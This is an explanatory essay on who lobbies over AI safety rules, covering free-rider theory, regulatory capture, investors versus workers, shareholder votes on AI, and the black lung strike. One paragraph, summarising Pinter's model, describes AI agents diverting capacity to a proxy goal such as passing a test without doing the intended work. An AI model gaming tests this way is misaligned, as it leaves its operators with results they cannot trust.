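# Who lobbies over AI safety regulation: workers, investors and the political economy of blocked safety rules

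## Why some groups lobby over safety rules and others do not

Companies, investors, workers and advocacy groups lobby to shape laws meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some groups with a large stake in these laws spend heavily on lobbying, while others barely lobby at all. Economists and political scientists have studied the same unevenness since the 1960s in fields as different as oil quotas and drug approval. They attribute much of it to the difficulty of organising. A few large companies can organise easily, but millions of scattered people usually cannot, even when they have more at stake in total.

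The costs and benefits of catastrophic-safety rules and workplace AI rules fall on different people. A catastrophic-safety rule aims to prevent very large harm from advanced AI. It may require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to assess risks before release, admit outside auditors, report serious incidents or keep training within limits. Its costs fall on a handful of developers, while nearly everyone benefits. A workplace AI rule governs how employers use AI on their own staff, for instance to hire, monitor, dismiss or replace them. Employers across the economy bear the costs, and the people who benefit can often name the job they expect to lose. A union may fight hard for a workplace rule and have no position on risk assessments for frontier models. One bill can contain both kinds of rule, and a few provisions, such as protection for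 employees of an AI company who report dangers, fit either description.

### How lobbying works, and why blocking is easier than passing

Lobbying, in the narrow sense, is direct contact with legislators and officials to influence their decisions. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that spend more than a set amount on lobbying to register and to report their spending and the subjects they lobby on. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) point out in *Lobbying and Policy Change* that the law's definition excludes campaigns that urge citizens to contact their representatives, testimony at public hearings and formal comments to agencies. Their study of Washington policy fights also shows that lobbyists spend more time working with allies than trying to convert opponents. About 40 percent of the advocates they identified were government officials,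 and outside groups mostly gave sympathetic legislators staff time, research and lists of colleagues to approach, which busy offices lack.

Elections offer a second route. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It can run advertisements for or against a legislator, so it may influence legislators as much through fear of future spending as through any votes it has already changed. A third route opens after a law passes, when an agency turns the law's general language into detailed requirements. The agency publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from anyone, answers the significant ones and issues a final version. A company's comment may change the text, and it puts on record the objections that the company's lawyers will later take to court.

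Opponents can block a safety rule at any stage, so supporters have to win at all of them. A federal bill needs a committee's approval and a floor vote in both chambers. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 votes out of 100 to end debate, and the president can veto a bill that passes. The rule then has to get through the agency and the courts. If a bill faces six stages with a four-in-five chance at each, it gets through all six about one time in four. Delay also helps opponents, because a bill that Congress has not passed within its two-year term lapses and its sponsors must start again.

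Consistent with this arithmetic, 68 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed had seen no change in policy after two years, and 58 had still seen none after four. Defenders of existing policy almost always formed a single side, while on 22 issues the people who wanted change disagreed about what it should be. Anyone who prefers the current law has this advantage, and that is not always industry. A company that wants Congress to override state laws already in force has to get its own bill through all the same stages.

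### The free-rider problem

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that, contrary to a common assumption, a large group will not necessarily act on a shared interest, even when every member is rational, self-interested and in full agreement about the goal. The obstacle is the free-rider problem, the incentive to let others provide a benefit that everyone will receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a standard example, clean air, in which each polluter's restraint makes too little difference for anyone to notice, including the polluter, so each has reason to keep polluting.

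Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $2 billion in total and bring 150 million workers $4 billion in benefits. Society would gain $2 billion overall. But each firm would lose an average of $400 million, while each worker would gain only about $27, so each worker would have much less reason to lobby.

Now suppose that a $30 million campaign by either side shifts the chance of passage by ten percentage points. For the workers as a group, that shift is worth $400 million, a tenth of $4 billion, and the campaign would cost them 20 cents each. But a single worker's 20 cents raises the chance of passage by less than one in a billion, which is worth about two millionths of a cent to that worker. The worker would also benefit from a campaign funded by the others without contributing, and would lose the 20 cents for nothing if the others didn't pay. By contrast, a ten-point drop in the chance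 of passage saves a single firm $40 million, so it would pay for the entire $30 million campaign alone, even though its four rivals would each gain $40 million without paying anything.

Small groups therefore do organise, but Olson thought that they usually spend less than would serve them best and that the largest member tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The five firms in the example would also spend too little if each acted alone. If a further $50 million would cut the chance of passage by another ten percentage points, the firms together would gain $200 million, but no single firm would pay $50 million for its own $40 million share. They need an agreement to split the cost, which five firms can easily reach.

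Olson saw two remedies for large groups. The first is a separate benefit that only paying members receive, such as insurance, technical advice or professional standing. The second is compulsion, and he concluded that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. Lobbying is a by-product in both cases, because people join for the service or because they must, and the organisation spends part of their dues on politics. Stigler observed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that nobody had yet tested the by-product idea empirically.

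By-product lobbies, which form for some other purpose, also tend to lobby on issues close to that purpose. A union that exists to bargain over pay and dismissal has staff who understand those issues and members who will notice if it neglects them. Rules on AI in the workplace fall within that work, but rules on how developers must test models before release do not, even if the same members would benefit from them.

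Olson's theory is limited in two ways. First, the $27 figure is an average, and a worker who could lose their whole livelihood, and who cannot diversify as an investor can, has much more reason to act. Second, Olson largely set aside charitable and religious bodies. He allowed that groups of altruists might act for a common cause but thought that this was "usually of no practical importance". A wealthy patron avoids the free-rider problem altogether by paying for an organisation that its beneficiaries would never fund, and a theory of self-interested members does little to explain when such a patron will appear.

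### Regulation as something industries obtain

Stigler extended the argument from which groups organise to what they gain by it. He argued that an industry can want regulation because the state can pay it subsidies, keep out new competitors, hobble substitutes and fix prices, which no private firm can do for itself. His central claim was that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit, and he considered burdensome rules exceptions. For example, in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good and where railways carried freight over long distances,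 over which trucks competed poorly.

On this account, voters do not punish such favours because each one takes too little from any one voter to be worth the effort of finding out about it. Stigler added that a politician who turned down ten industries would make ten determined enemies, and could not expect to win office on the gratitude of everyone spared a slightly higher price.

Regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation by the regulated industry for its own benefit, became the usual name for this. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, came to think that the theory better explains how regulation is run than why it is introduced. Writing in ProMarket (2021), he noted that industries fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s, and then took a leading part in how agencies applied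 them. According to passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the worker-safety, product-safety and environmental rules of the 1970s cut across many industries, which "invariably" resisted them. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly conclude in *Capturing Regulatory Reality* that Stigler identified a real problem but exaggerated it into something close to an iron law.

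Peltzman saw firsthand how hard it can be to change existing rules when he served in 1970 and 1971 on a White House committee that wanted more competition in rail and road freight. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the shippers and railways that stood to gain did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called the officials in, explained that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and had the plan killed. Four years later, as president, Ford asked for the same reform, and Congress enacted all of it within five years. The truckers and their union still opposed it, but inflation was rising and the government was paying billions to cover a bankrupt railway's losses, so keeping the existing rules had become expensive.

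The distinction between creating a rule and running it matters for AI because opponents of catastrophic-safety rules often describe them as capture, arguing that large developers welcome costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. An effect on small rivals is weak evidence about who asked for a rule, since banks, for example, may come to live comfortably with a law they opposed. But rules can burden small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist gives the examples of drug approval, which large firms can afford more easily, and the 2010 banking reforms, after which many small banks closed. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that AI's computing needs have concentrated capital and so increased the technology sector's interest in capture.

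James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, thought regulatory capture was only one of several possibilities. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test the capture theory, and he set out his own theory in the last chapter of the resulting book. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that Wilson classified policy changes by whether their costs and benefits are each concentrated on a few people or spread over many. The examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

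| | Concentrated benefits | Dispersed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Dispersed costs** | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Stigler's truckers and oil refiners are examples of client politics, where a few gain, everyone pays a little and nobody objects. A catastrophic-safety rule falls under entrepreneurial politics, where a few firms pay and the public gains. Such a rule passes only if somebody takes up the public's cause, typically a legislator or campaigner who can use a scandal or accident to put opponents on the defensive. A workplace AI rule that protects one well-organised trade is closer to interest-group politics, with an employers' association on one side and a union on the other.

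### What an organised group's money can buy

None of this yet explains how far a government will bend. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, built a model to answer that question for tariffs, and it carries over to other rules. Politicians in the model care about two things, the contributions they collect and the welfare of voters as a whole. Write *a* for the weight they put on a dollar of general welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. Each organised group offers to pay according to how much it gains or loses from a policy, so contributions rise and fall with the welfare of the organised. The government then ends up choosing whatever maximises

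welfare of organised groups + *a* × welfare of everyone.

A dollar gained by an organised group thus counts for 1 + *a*, and a dollar gained by anyone else counts for *a* alone.

Take the earlier rule, with only the five firms organised. The workers' $4 billion counts for 4*a* and the firms' $2 billion for 2(1 + *a*), so the value of the rule to the government is

4*a* − 2(1 + *a*) = 2*a* − 2.

The rule fails whenever *a* is below 1, although society would gain $2 billion from it. If the workers also organise, the value becomes 2(1 + *a*) and the rule passes at any *a*. If only some workers organise, the threshold for *a* falls to 0.5 when they hold a quarter of the benefit and to zero when they hold half.

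The size of the benefit matters just as much. When only the losers are organised, the threshold equals the cost divided by the net gain. A rule that costs $2 billion and brings $2.2 billion in benefits passes only if *a* is above 10. If the same rule brought $40 billion, *a* would need to be above only about 0.05. For a catastrophic-safety rule, the benefit is the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm, on which experts disagree. A lobby that persuades officials that the risk is small can therefore achieve more than one that donates large sums.

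Estimates from trade data also suggest that *a* is high enough for the $4 billion rule to pass. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, found that American tariffs and other trade barriers in 1983 fitted the model only if the government weighed welfare 50 to 88 times as heavily as contributions. For India, Dutoit, Grether and Olarreaga put the figure at about 3. At 50, the five firms would have to offer $100 billion to stop the rule, fifty times what it would cost them. These estimates concern tariffs, and a survey by Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2008), in *Is Protection Really for Sale*, concluded that the model still needed more compelling tests. But if the estimates are even roughly right, and industries do sometimes block rules that would benefit the public, they must do so by some means other than outbidding the public for a politician who knows what the rule is worth. Possible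 explanations include doubt about the benefits and the many stages at which a bill can stall.

### How the theory fares against the record

Baumgartner and colleagues studied a random sample of lobbying issues, because most evidence on lobbying comes from famous cases, which are a poor guide to what usually happens. They picked organisations from federal disclosure reports, in proportion to how actively they lobbied, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees that Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002 and followed the issues for four years. They sorted the participants in these issues into 214 sides, each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome.

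The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 percent of the issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47 percent. The study's main explanation is that when one side mobilises, its opponents do too. Most sides also include both rich and poor members, so the two sides tend to have similar amounts of money. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance.

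When one side did have more resources, the advantage mattered more than the roughly 50-50 figures suggest. Other things equal, a move from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised the defenders' chance of keeping existing policy for two years from 76 to 94 percent, and the challengers' chance of winning some change from 17 to 32 percent. Both effects were weaker by the fourth year, and the challengers' had almost disappeared. The president mattered more than money. When the administration wanted change, the defenders' chance of keeping existing policy fell from 88 to 29 percent.

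Business won nine of the 11 issues on which it directly opposed labour, and nine of the 16 on which it opposed citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations. The numbers are small, but unions appear to do better with partners than alone.

More of Olson's theory survives this study than the headline finding implies, because the sample includes only issues that lobbyists were already working on. A group that never organised had no lobbyist to interview, so the study cannot show how often such groups lose. The authors also stress that existing policy already reflects what groups won in earlier rounds of lobbying, which makes it unsurprising that the wealthy do not keep winning more. AI is a young field with few earlier rounds, and existing policy is often just the absence of a rule, which suits developers well enough. The fieldwork also predates super PACs, which arrived in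 2010. Even when the two sides' spending cancels out, some groups may have more influence than others. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the positions of a small, entrenched top tier of groups still affect which policies pass.

Olson's argument leaves out public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper studied how salience, the attention voters pay to an issue, affected the rules for hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can put thousands of people out of work, yet voters rarely follow the rules that govern them, parties see little to gain, and managers' organisations largely get the rules they want. For comparison, *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* covers an issue that does make voters angry. Culpepper concludes in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic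 Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." A decade later, in *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, he judged that quiet lobbying still seemed to be thriving despite the rise of populist politics.

Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between salience and whether policy changed. Attention may still weaken business without making change more likely, since it also draws in more opponents and more money on every side. Campaigners try to raise an issue's salience, companies often try to lower it, and it can differ between parts of one law. Voters may care a great deal whether AI is dangerous but never hear how a bill defines the models it covers, even though that definition can determine whether the bill binds anyone.

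*Strength in Numbers* (Trumbull, 2012) is the most direct attack on Olson. Trumbull argues that the record contradicts the view that consumers are too scattered to matter, citing European agricultural policy and US drug policy, where weak interests prevailed over industry. In his account, diffuse interests seldom lack organisation, but they struggle to convince legislators that their aims are more legitimate than industry's. They overcome this through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, regulators and part of the industry unite around a story about the public good, such as protection from harm.

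Coalitions between companies and citizens' groups do not always win. In one of Baumgartner's cases, drug companies put in $5,000 each and AIDS activists $500 each to lobby for federal money for AIDS drugs, and they got it. In another, telephone companies paid for a whole campaign against a 3 percent excise tax and recruited dozens of citizens' groups to give it a human face, but the tax stayed. Maraam Dwidar, who tracked 1,700 coalitions for social and economic justice, likewise reports in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners* that only certain kinds of partnership reliably help their members succeed. A diffuse interest that depends on a stronger ally also gets a hearing only on questions where their interests happen to match. The consumer groups in the telephone campaign sincerely wanted the tax gone, but the companies had chosen the subject and paid for the campaign.

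## How diversified investors and undiversified workers weigh a safety rule

An investor with $100,000 can put $1,000 into each of 100 companies. If each company has a 5 percent chance of failing, the investor can expect to lose about $5,000 on average, the same as if all the money were in one company. But if one failure does not make another more likely, the chance of losing everything falls from 5 percent to practically nothing. Spreading wealth over many assets so that no single loss is ruinous is called diversification. An index fund diversifies for a very small fee by buying shares in nearly every company on a stock market.

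Most workers' largest asset is their future earnings, and they cannot diversify it the way investors diversify their savings. A translator cannot sell 90 percent of her next thirty years' pay and buy small shares in the earnings of nurses, electricians and lawyers. No buyer could be sure she would keep working once she had the money. She can hold only one or two jobs at a time, and a new trade takes years to learn. If AI replaces translators, other agencies will be cutting translation jobs just when she needs one.

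*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon 2021) sets out the distinction investors use between idiosyncratic risk, which affects a particular company, and systematic risk, which affects the whole portfolio. Diversification doesn't protect against systematic risk. If a single event could ruin all 100 companies, the investor would be no safer than with one. The translator's job loss barely affects an index fund, which may even gain if companies save on wages, but a catastrophe that damaged the whole economy would hurt the fund. Diversified investors therefore have a financial reason to support catastrophic-safety rules, but much less reason to support workplace AI rules.

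### Three holders and one rule

Suppose a catastrophic-safety rule imposes costs that cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent. In return, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy 40 percent of everyone's wealth, including the value of workers' future earnings. For someone with a fraction *s* of their wealth in AI companies, the rule costs 0.10*s*. If the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d*, that is worth 0.40*d*. The holder gains whenever

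0.40*d* > 0.10*s*, or *d* > *s*/4.

| Holder | Share of wealth in AI companies | Cost of the rule, as share of wealth | Cut in risk needed to gain | Net result if risk falls by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investor | 80% | 8% | more than 20 points | −6% |
| Index investor | 15% | 1.5% | more than 3.75 points | +0.5% |
| Worker with no shares | 0% | 0% | any cut | +2% |

These three people can agree on every fact about the risk and still disagree about the rule. They also differ in how much they care. If the rule cuts the risk by five points, an AI investor worth $1 billion loses $60 million, while an index investor with $200,000 gains $1,000. The index investor favors the rule only slightly, and the free-rider problem leaves little reason to act on that preference.

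The table's figures assume that losing a dollar hurts rich and poor people equally. If people care about proportional changes in wealth, so that losing half hurts as much as doubling helps, the thresholds fall to about 16 points for the AI investor and 3 for the index investor. A boom in AI shares has a larger effect. Index funds hold companies in proportion to their market value, so if AI companies grew to 40 percent of the market, the index investor would need a cut of 10 points and would have interests closer to the AI investor's without making any trades.

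The calculation for the worker leaves out the rule's effect on jobs. A rule that slowed the spread of AI might save the translator's job but reduce an electrician's work on data centres. If the rule added two points to the electrician's chance of losing a job, and that loss took away 20 percent of lifetime earnings, the expected cost would be 0.4 percent. The electrician would then need the risk of catastrophe to fall by more than one point to benefit from the rule. Many workers also have pensions. A worker with a fifth of their total wealth in an index fund has 3 percent of that total in AI companies, and needs the risk to fall by 0.75 points.

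### When the catastrophe is extinction

If the catastrophe were human extinction, everyone would lose everything, and the same arithmetic would lower the AI investor's threshold from 20 points to 8 and the index investor's from 3.75 to 1.5. Investors can partly hedge a 40 percent loss with assets that hold their value in a crisis, but they can't hedge against extinction because nobody would be alive to benefit.

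Wealth is also a poor measure of what people would lose. In 2024, the economist Charles Jones studied the trade-off between AI-driven growth and existential risk. As Chen (2026) recounts in *Hedging the Singularity*, Jones identified greater aversion to risk and higher consumption as reasons for people to refuse this gamble. Consumption matters because people who already live well put a higher value on what they have.

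A simple formula illustrates the effect of income. Let a life at consumption *c* have a value of 7 − 1/*c*, where average consumption is 1 and death has a value of zero. An average life is then worth 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Someone offered unlimited wealth in exchange for a probability δ of extinction should accept only if

7(1 − δ) > 7 − 1/*c*, or δ < 1/(7*c*).

A person with average consumption would accept a risk of up to 14 percent, while someone who consumes ten times as much would accept only 1.4 percent. The 7 is arbitrary, but the pattern holds whenever more consumption always helps and the total value of consumption has a ceiling.

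This can reverse the order of the three holders. Suppose a loss of wealth reduces consumption in the same proportion. An AI investor with average consumption would gain from the rule if it cut the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points. One who consumes a thousand times the average would need a cut of only about one in 80,000, because losing 8 percent of a very large income hardly changes how that person lives. A billionaire who opposes the rule is therefore unlikely to be protecting a personal standard of living. He or she may think the risk is negligible, doubt that the rule would reduce it, or want the money for other ends, such as control of a company or philanthropy. The result would also weaken if AI lengthened lives, because rich people cannot already buy those extra years.

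### Investors who own a slice of everything

Without a rule, investors decide separately how much to put into AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) explains how they can invest too much even when they understand the danger. In the model, companies give computing capacity to AI agents that value both profit and a proxy, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. The more capacity the agents divert to the proxy, the more likely a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Investors account for this danger when they value AI capacity, but each treats the probability of the loss as fixed because one company's capacity hardly changes it.

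In a single-sector model, under Pinter's conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would make people better off. He also constructs a two-sector example in which the market invests too little in one sector. More AI capacity in consumer devices makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so the software companies' agents find useful work more attractive and total diversion falls. A charge on AI capacity then raises welfare if it is applied to one sector and lowers welfare if it is applied to the other. The model therefore supports coordination more strongly than it supports any particular limit on investment.

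A universal owner, an investor so large and diversified that it holds a slice of the whole economy, has a different incentive because it bears the harms that one holding causes to others. A project might earn one company $1 billion but raise the chance of a $10 trillion loss across all companies by one in a thousand, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. A founder who owns half the company and little else gains $500 million and bears only a small part of that loss. A universal owner with 5 percent of every company gains $50 million but expects to lose $500 million from the added risk, so it should want to stop the project. An ordinary saver with an index fund has the same interest on a tiny scale, but no influence.

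Madison Condon, a legal scholar, made this argument about climate change in 2020. *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2023) illustrates it with ExxonMobil. Forcing the company to cut emissions might lower its value but raise the value of other companies that climate change would harm, and a universal owner holds them all. Gordon applies the argument to systematic risk, meaning risk to the market as a whole. He argues that diversified investors should accept lower returns on part of their portfolio if that reduces systematic risk enough. For example, they should support the managers of a large bank against shareholders who want it to take more risk, since the bank's failure could damage every other holding. Selling the bank's shares would not protect them from that damage. He adds that they may favour government regulation of systematic risk.

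Goshen and Hamdani cite work by Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who found that Delaware corporate law and federal rules prohibit openly sacrificing one company's value to benefit the rest of a portfolio. Gordon's approach avoids some of this legal problem because he bases it on the financial interests of a fund's own investors.

Fund managers also have weak incentives to engage with companies. Savers own the wealth in an index fund, but the manager usually casts the votes. According to UAO Research (2026), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in 2019 that the manager bears the cost of serious engagement with a company, while the benefit is spread across the market and shared with competing managers. In the example above, stopping the project would be worth $450 million to the clients of a manager with 5 percent of every company. At a fee of 0.05 percent a year, the manager would earn an extra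 $225,000 a year. It would pay for the whole campaign, but rival index funds would rise just as much, so it couldn't use better returns to attract new clients.

*Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (Quigley 2019) distinguishes universal owners, such as pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, from the managers they hire. Quigley argues that the managers' incentives discourage them from dealing with climate change and other catastrophic risks, so the owners end up financing conduct that harms them.

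Goshen and Hamdani doubt that index managers could cut emissions even if they wanted to, because this requires detailed knowledge of each company and coordination across the economy, and the managers can provide neither. Funds that promise to do good also promise to match the market's returns, but a fund that had sold its oil and gas shares before 2022 missed a 57 percent rise in a year when the American market fell 19 percent. Goshen and Hamdani conclude that stewardship, the use of votes and private pressure to influence companies, is "a very poor substitute for environmental regulation". They point out that large managers already lobby skilfully for their own interests, and want these managers to lobby for rules on emissions instead. Applied to AI, their argument implies that a universal owner would do more good by lobbying legislators than by lobbying Meta's board.

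### How shareholders voted on AI

Votes at companies' annual meetings offer a partial test of the universal-owner argument. Shareholders can propose resolutions, many of which ask the company to report on a risk. Stewart (2026) found in *US Proxy-Voting Trends* that BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard supported an average of 7.5 percent of shareholder resolutions at large and mid-sized American companies in 2025, compared with 28.8 percent among 40 managers outside the top ten. If broad ownership made investors more concerned about harm to the wider economy, these three, as the largest index managers, should have been among the strongest supporters.

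The two largest asset managers supported almost no proposals on social and environmental questions. BlackRock backed 3 of 352 proposals on climate, nature and companies' effects on people in 2025 (Morrison, 2026, *BlackRock Releases Investment Stewardship Report*), and Vanguard backed none of 241 (Society for Corporate Governance, 2026, *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report*). BlackRock's main reasons were that companies already had processes for the risks and that the proposals were too prescriptive. A manager can oppose a badly written proposal and still worry about the risk, but BlackRock's votes show little sign of pressure on companies.

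Shareholder support for AI proposals has fallen as their number has grown. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), those at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4 percent of the vote in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. The most popular proposal in 2026 asked Amazon how AI and data centres would affect its climate targets, and won 18.4 percent. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI won 3.7 percent, and one for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon won 0.001 percent.

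Founder control lowers these averages. Some shares in Alphabet and Meta carry ten votes each, and Glass Lewis puts the founders' share of the votes at 52.9 percent at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta, although they own less than a fifth of either company. At Meta's meeting on May 27, 2026, all ten shareholder proposals failed. The first column of results below is calculated from the vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The second comes from Mr. CorpGov's blog post *Meta AGM Results* (2026), which removes Mark Zuckerberg's votes from those against.

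| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | In favour, all votes | In favour, without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on climate commitments and data centres | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Without Zuckerberg's votes, the proposal for one vote per share would have passed easily, but all three AI-related proposals would still have failed. The other shareholders voted against him on their own voting rights, so deference to him cannot explain their votes on AI. Meta's filing shows that the proposal that won about 27 percent at this meeting was for an annual vote on executive pay, not for AI governance as UAO Research reported.

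Norway's $2.3 trillion sovereign wealth fund comes closer than an index manager to the universal owner of the theory. It owns shares in about 7,200 companies and does not have to compete for savers. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, supported the chatbot assessment and one vote per share at Meta but opposed the AI data report because it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed or reported the risk. At Alphabet, it backed an outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation and opposed the change to the audit committee. The fund votes on AI case by case, but its votes have little effect. The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment* (2026) reports that the fund holds 1.2 percent of Meta's shares and 0.5 percent of the votes.

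Similar minorities of shareholders have supported AI proposals at other companies. BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports that 86 percent of the votes at Shopify went against a church pension plan's proposal for a responsible AI policy. The group that filed the proposal for the plan estimated that 26.7 percent of independent shareholders were in favour. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), over 26 percent voted at Microsoft in 2025 for a report on whether the company's checks prevent customers from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. Microsoft's shareholders are due to vote on the issue again on December 8, 2026.

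Even resolutions may become harder for investors to use. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in September to end the agency's oversight of shareholder resolutions and leave it to the states.

The AI topics that Glass Lewis lists, which include deepfakes, discrimination and data centres' energy use, do not include the kind of catastrophe in the three-holder example. A report from one company would also not restrain its rivals, whereas a law would bind them all. An investor could therefore reasonably reject all these proposals and still welcome a catastrophic-safety rule. But managers who will not vote for a report, even though voting costs them almost nothing, seem unlikely to pay for a lobbying campaign.

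### Households that cannot buy private AI companies

The three-holder example gives workers no stake in AI companies. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board writing in a personal capacity, asks what happens if households can buy some AI shares but not the ones they most need. His model has a single representative household, which invests in public shares, and a group of AI owners, who also hold private stakes that the household cannot buy, such as founders' shares and stakes in companies that have not yet gone public. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the main version, a singularity raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25 percent less.

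Public AI shares pay out more in a singularity, so they offer partial insurance. With a 1 percent annual chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, the household is willing to pay 26.5 times annual dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. Shares are worthless to the household if it dies, so if a fifth of singularities end in extinction, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

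Chen then lets the household block AI development, which permanently lowers its consumption by 1 percent. He also adds a good singularity, in which the household's share of total consumption rises. In his numerical example, the household starts with 70 percent of total consumption, and the singularity has a 70 percent chance of being good and a 30 percent chance of being bad. Leaving extinction aside, the good outcome multiplies the household's consumption by about 2.1 and the bad one by 0.75. On average, its consumption would rise by more than 70 percent, but the household still blocks AI. It would not do so if it could buy the private shares, because its consumption would then rise by 50 percent in either case.

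Development is efficient in this model in the sense that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. A household that expects no compensation can rationally refuse development, but this result depends heavily on how risk-averse the household is. Chen's example sets risk aversion at 10, where losing a quarter of consumption hurts about twelve times as much as the good outcome helps. At 4, the value the paper uses to explain share prices, the loss hurts only about one and a half times as much, and the household would accept the gamble. The model also lets the household block AI by itself. Real households would first have to organise, and the free-rider problem would make that difficult.

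AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen supplied a set of tests and an outline of about a page and a half, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted, checked and revised the text. He picked the best of five drafts, corrected a handful of errors by hand and wrote the preface, where he admits that Proposition 3, the formal version of the blocking result, is incorrect as written. He says the proposition holds without extinction risk. He should have told the agents to leave extinction out of that part of the model, and the agents assigned to find errors missed the problem. The draft also gives extinction a value of zero and every living household a negative value, which strangely makes extinction the best outcome.

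The household in Chen's model would block even perfectly safe AI because the gains go to other people. Workers in that position might support a catastrophic-safety rule mainly because it slows AI down, and lose interest if someone offered them a share of the gains. Chen considers taxing AI owners after a singularity and paying the money to households. In one case, total consumption rises tenfold while the household's own consumption halves. A 30 percent tax would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. But the household would have to trust that a government would still impose the tax once AI owners controlled most of the economy.

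Wider share ownership is the other obvious remedy, and an experiment in Israel suggests it could change how people vote as well as their incomes. Before the 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo randomly gave likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. Those voters shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process. Jha and Shayo attributed the shift to greater awareness of what conflict costs the economy, and ruled out a direct financial incentive to vote a particular way as the cause.

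With AI, the effect would depend largely on which shares people received. A broad index fund might draw their attention to risks that threaten the whole economy. Shares in AI companies would also mean they could lose money from a safety rule, as employees paid partly in such shares already can. A worker who received AI shares worth a tenth of their wealth would no longer gain from every cut in the risk of the 40 percent loss, only from cuts of more than 2.5 percentage points.

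## Coal dust and repetitive strain: two American workplace safety rules

In early 1969, about 40,000 West Virginia coal miners stopped work until their state agreed to compensate victims of black lung disease. By the end of the year, Congress had passed a law that limited dust in coal mines. In March 2001, Congress repealed a rule that had taken effect two months earlier and was meant to protect about 102 million workers from strain injuries. Business groups fought both measures. The miners were a small group with much at stake, while the strain-injury rule covered people in almost every kind of job, most of whom could expect only a small gain.

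Olson's theory predicts both outcomes, but the cases also differ in how many people had died, which party held power and how much the rules would cost. A more recent dispute over silica dust in mines helps to separate these explanations, because miners formally won protection that they have so far not received.

### The black lung strike

Black lung, or coal workers' pneumoconiosis, is an incurable disease in which inhaled dust scars the lungs. New cutting machines made mines dustier from the 1950s on. *Black Lung Revolt in West Virginia*, a report from the time of the strike, reported that one in ten working miners and one in five former miners in Appalachia had X-ray evidence of the disease. Many American doctors nevertheless regarded "miner's asthma" as a normal and harmless result of the work. According to e-WV's *Black Lung Movement*, three federal studies between 1924 and 1945 failed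 to change this view, although Britain recognised the disease as grounds for compensation in 1943.

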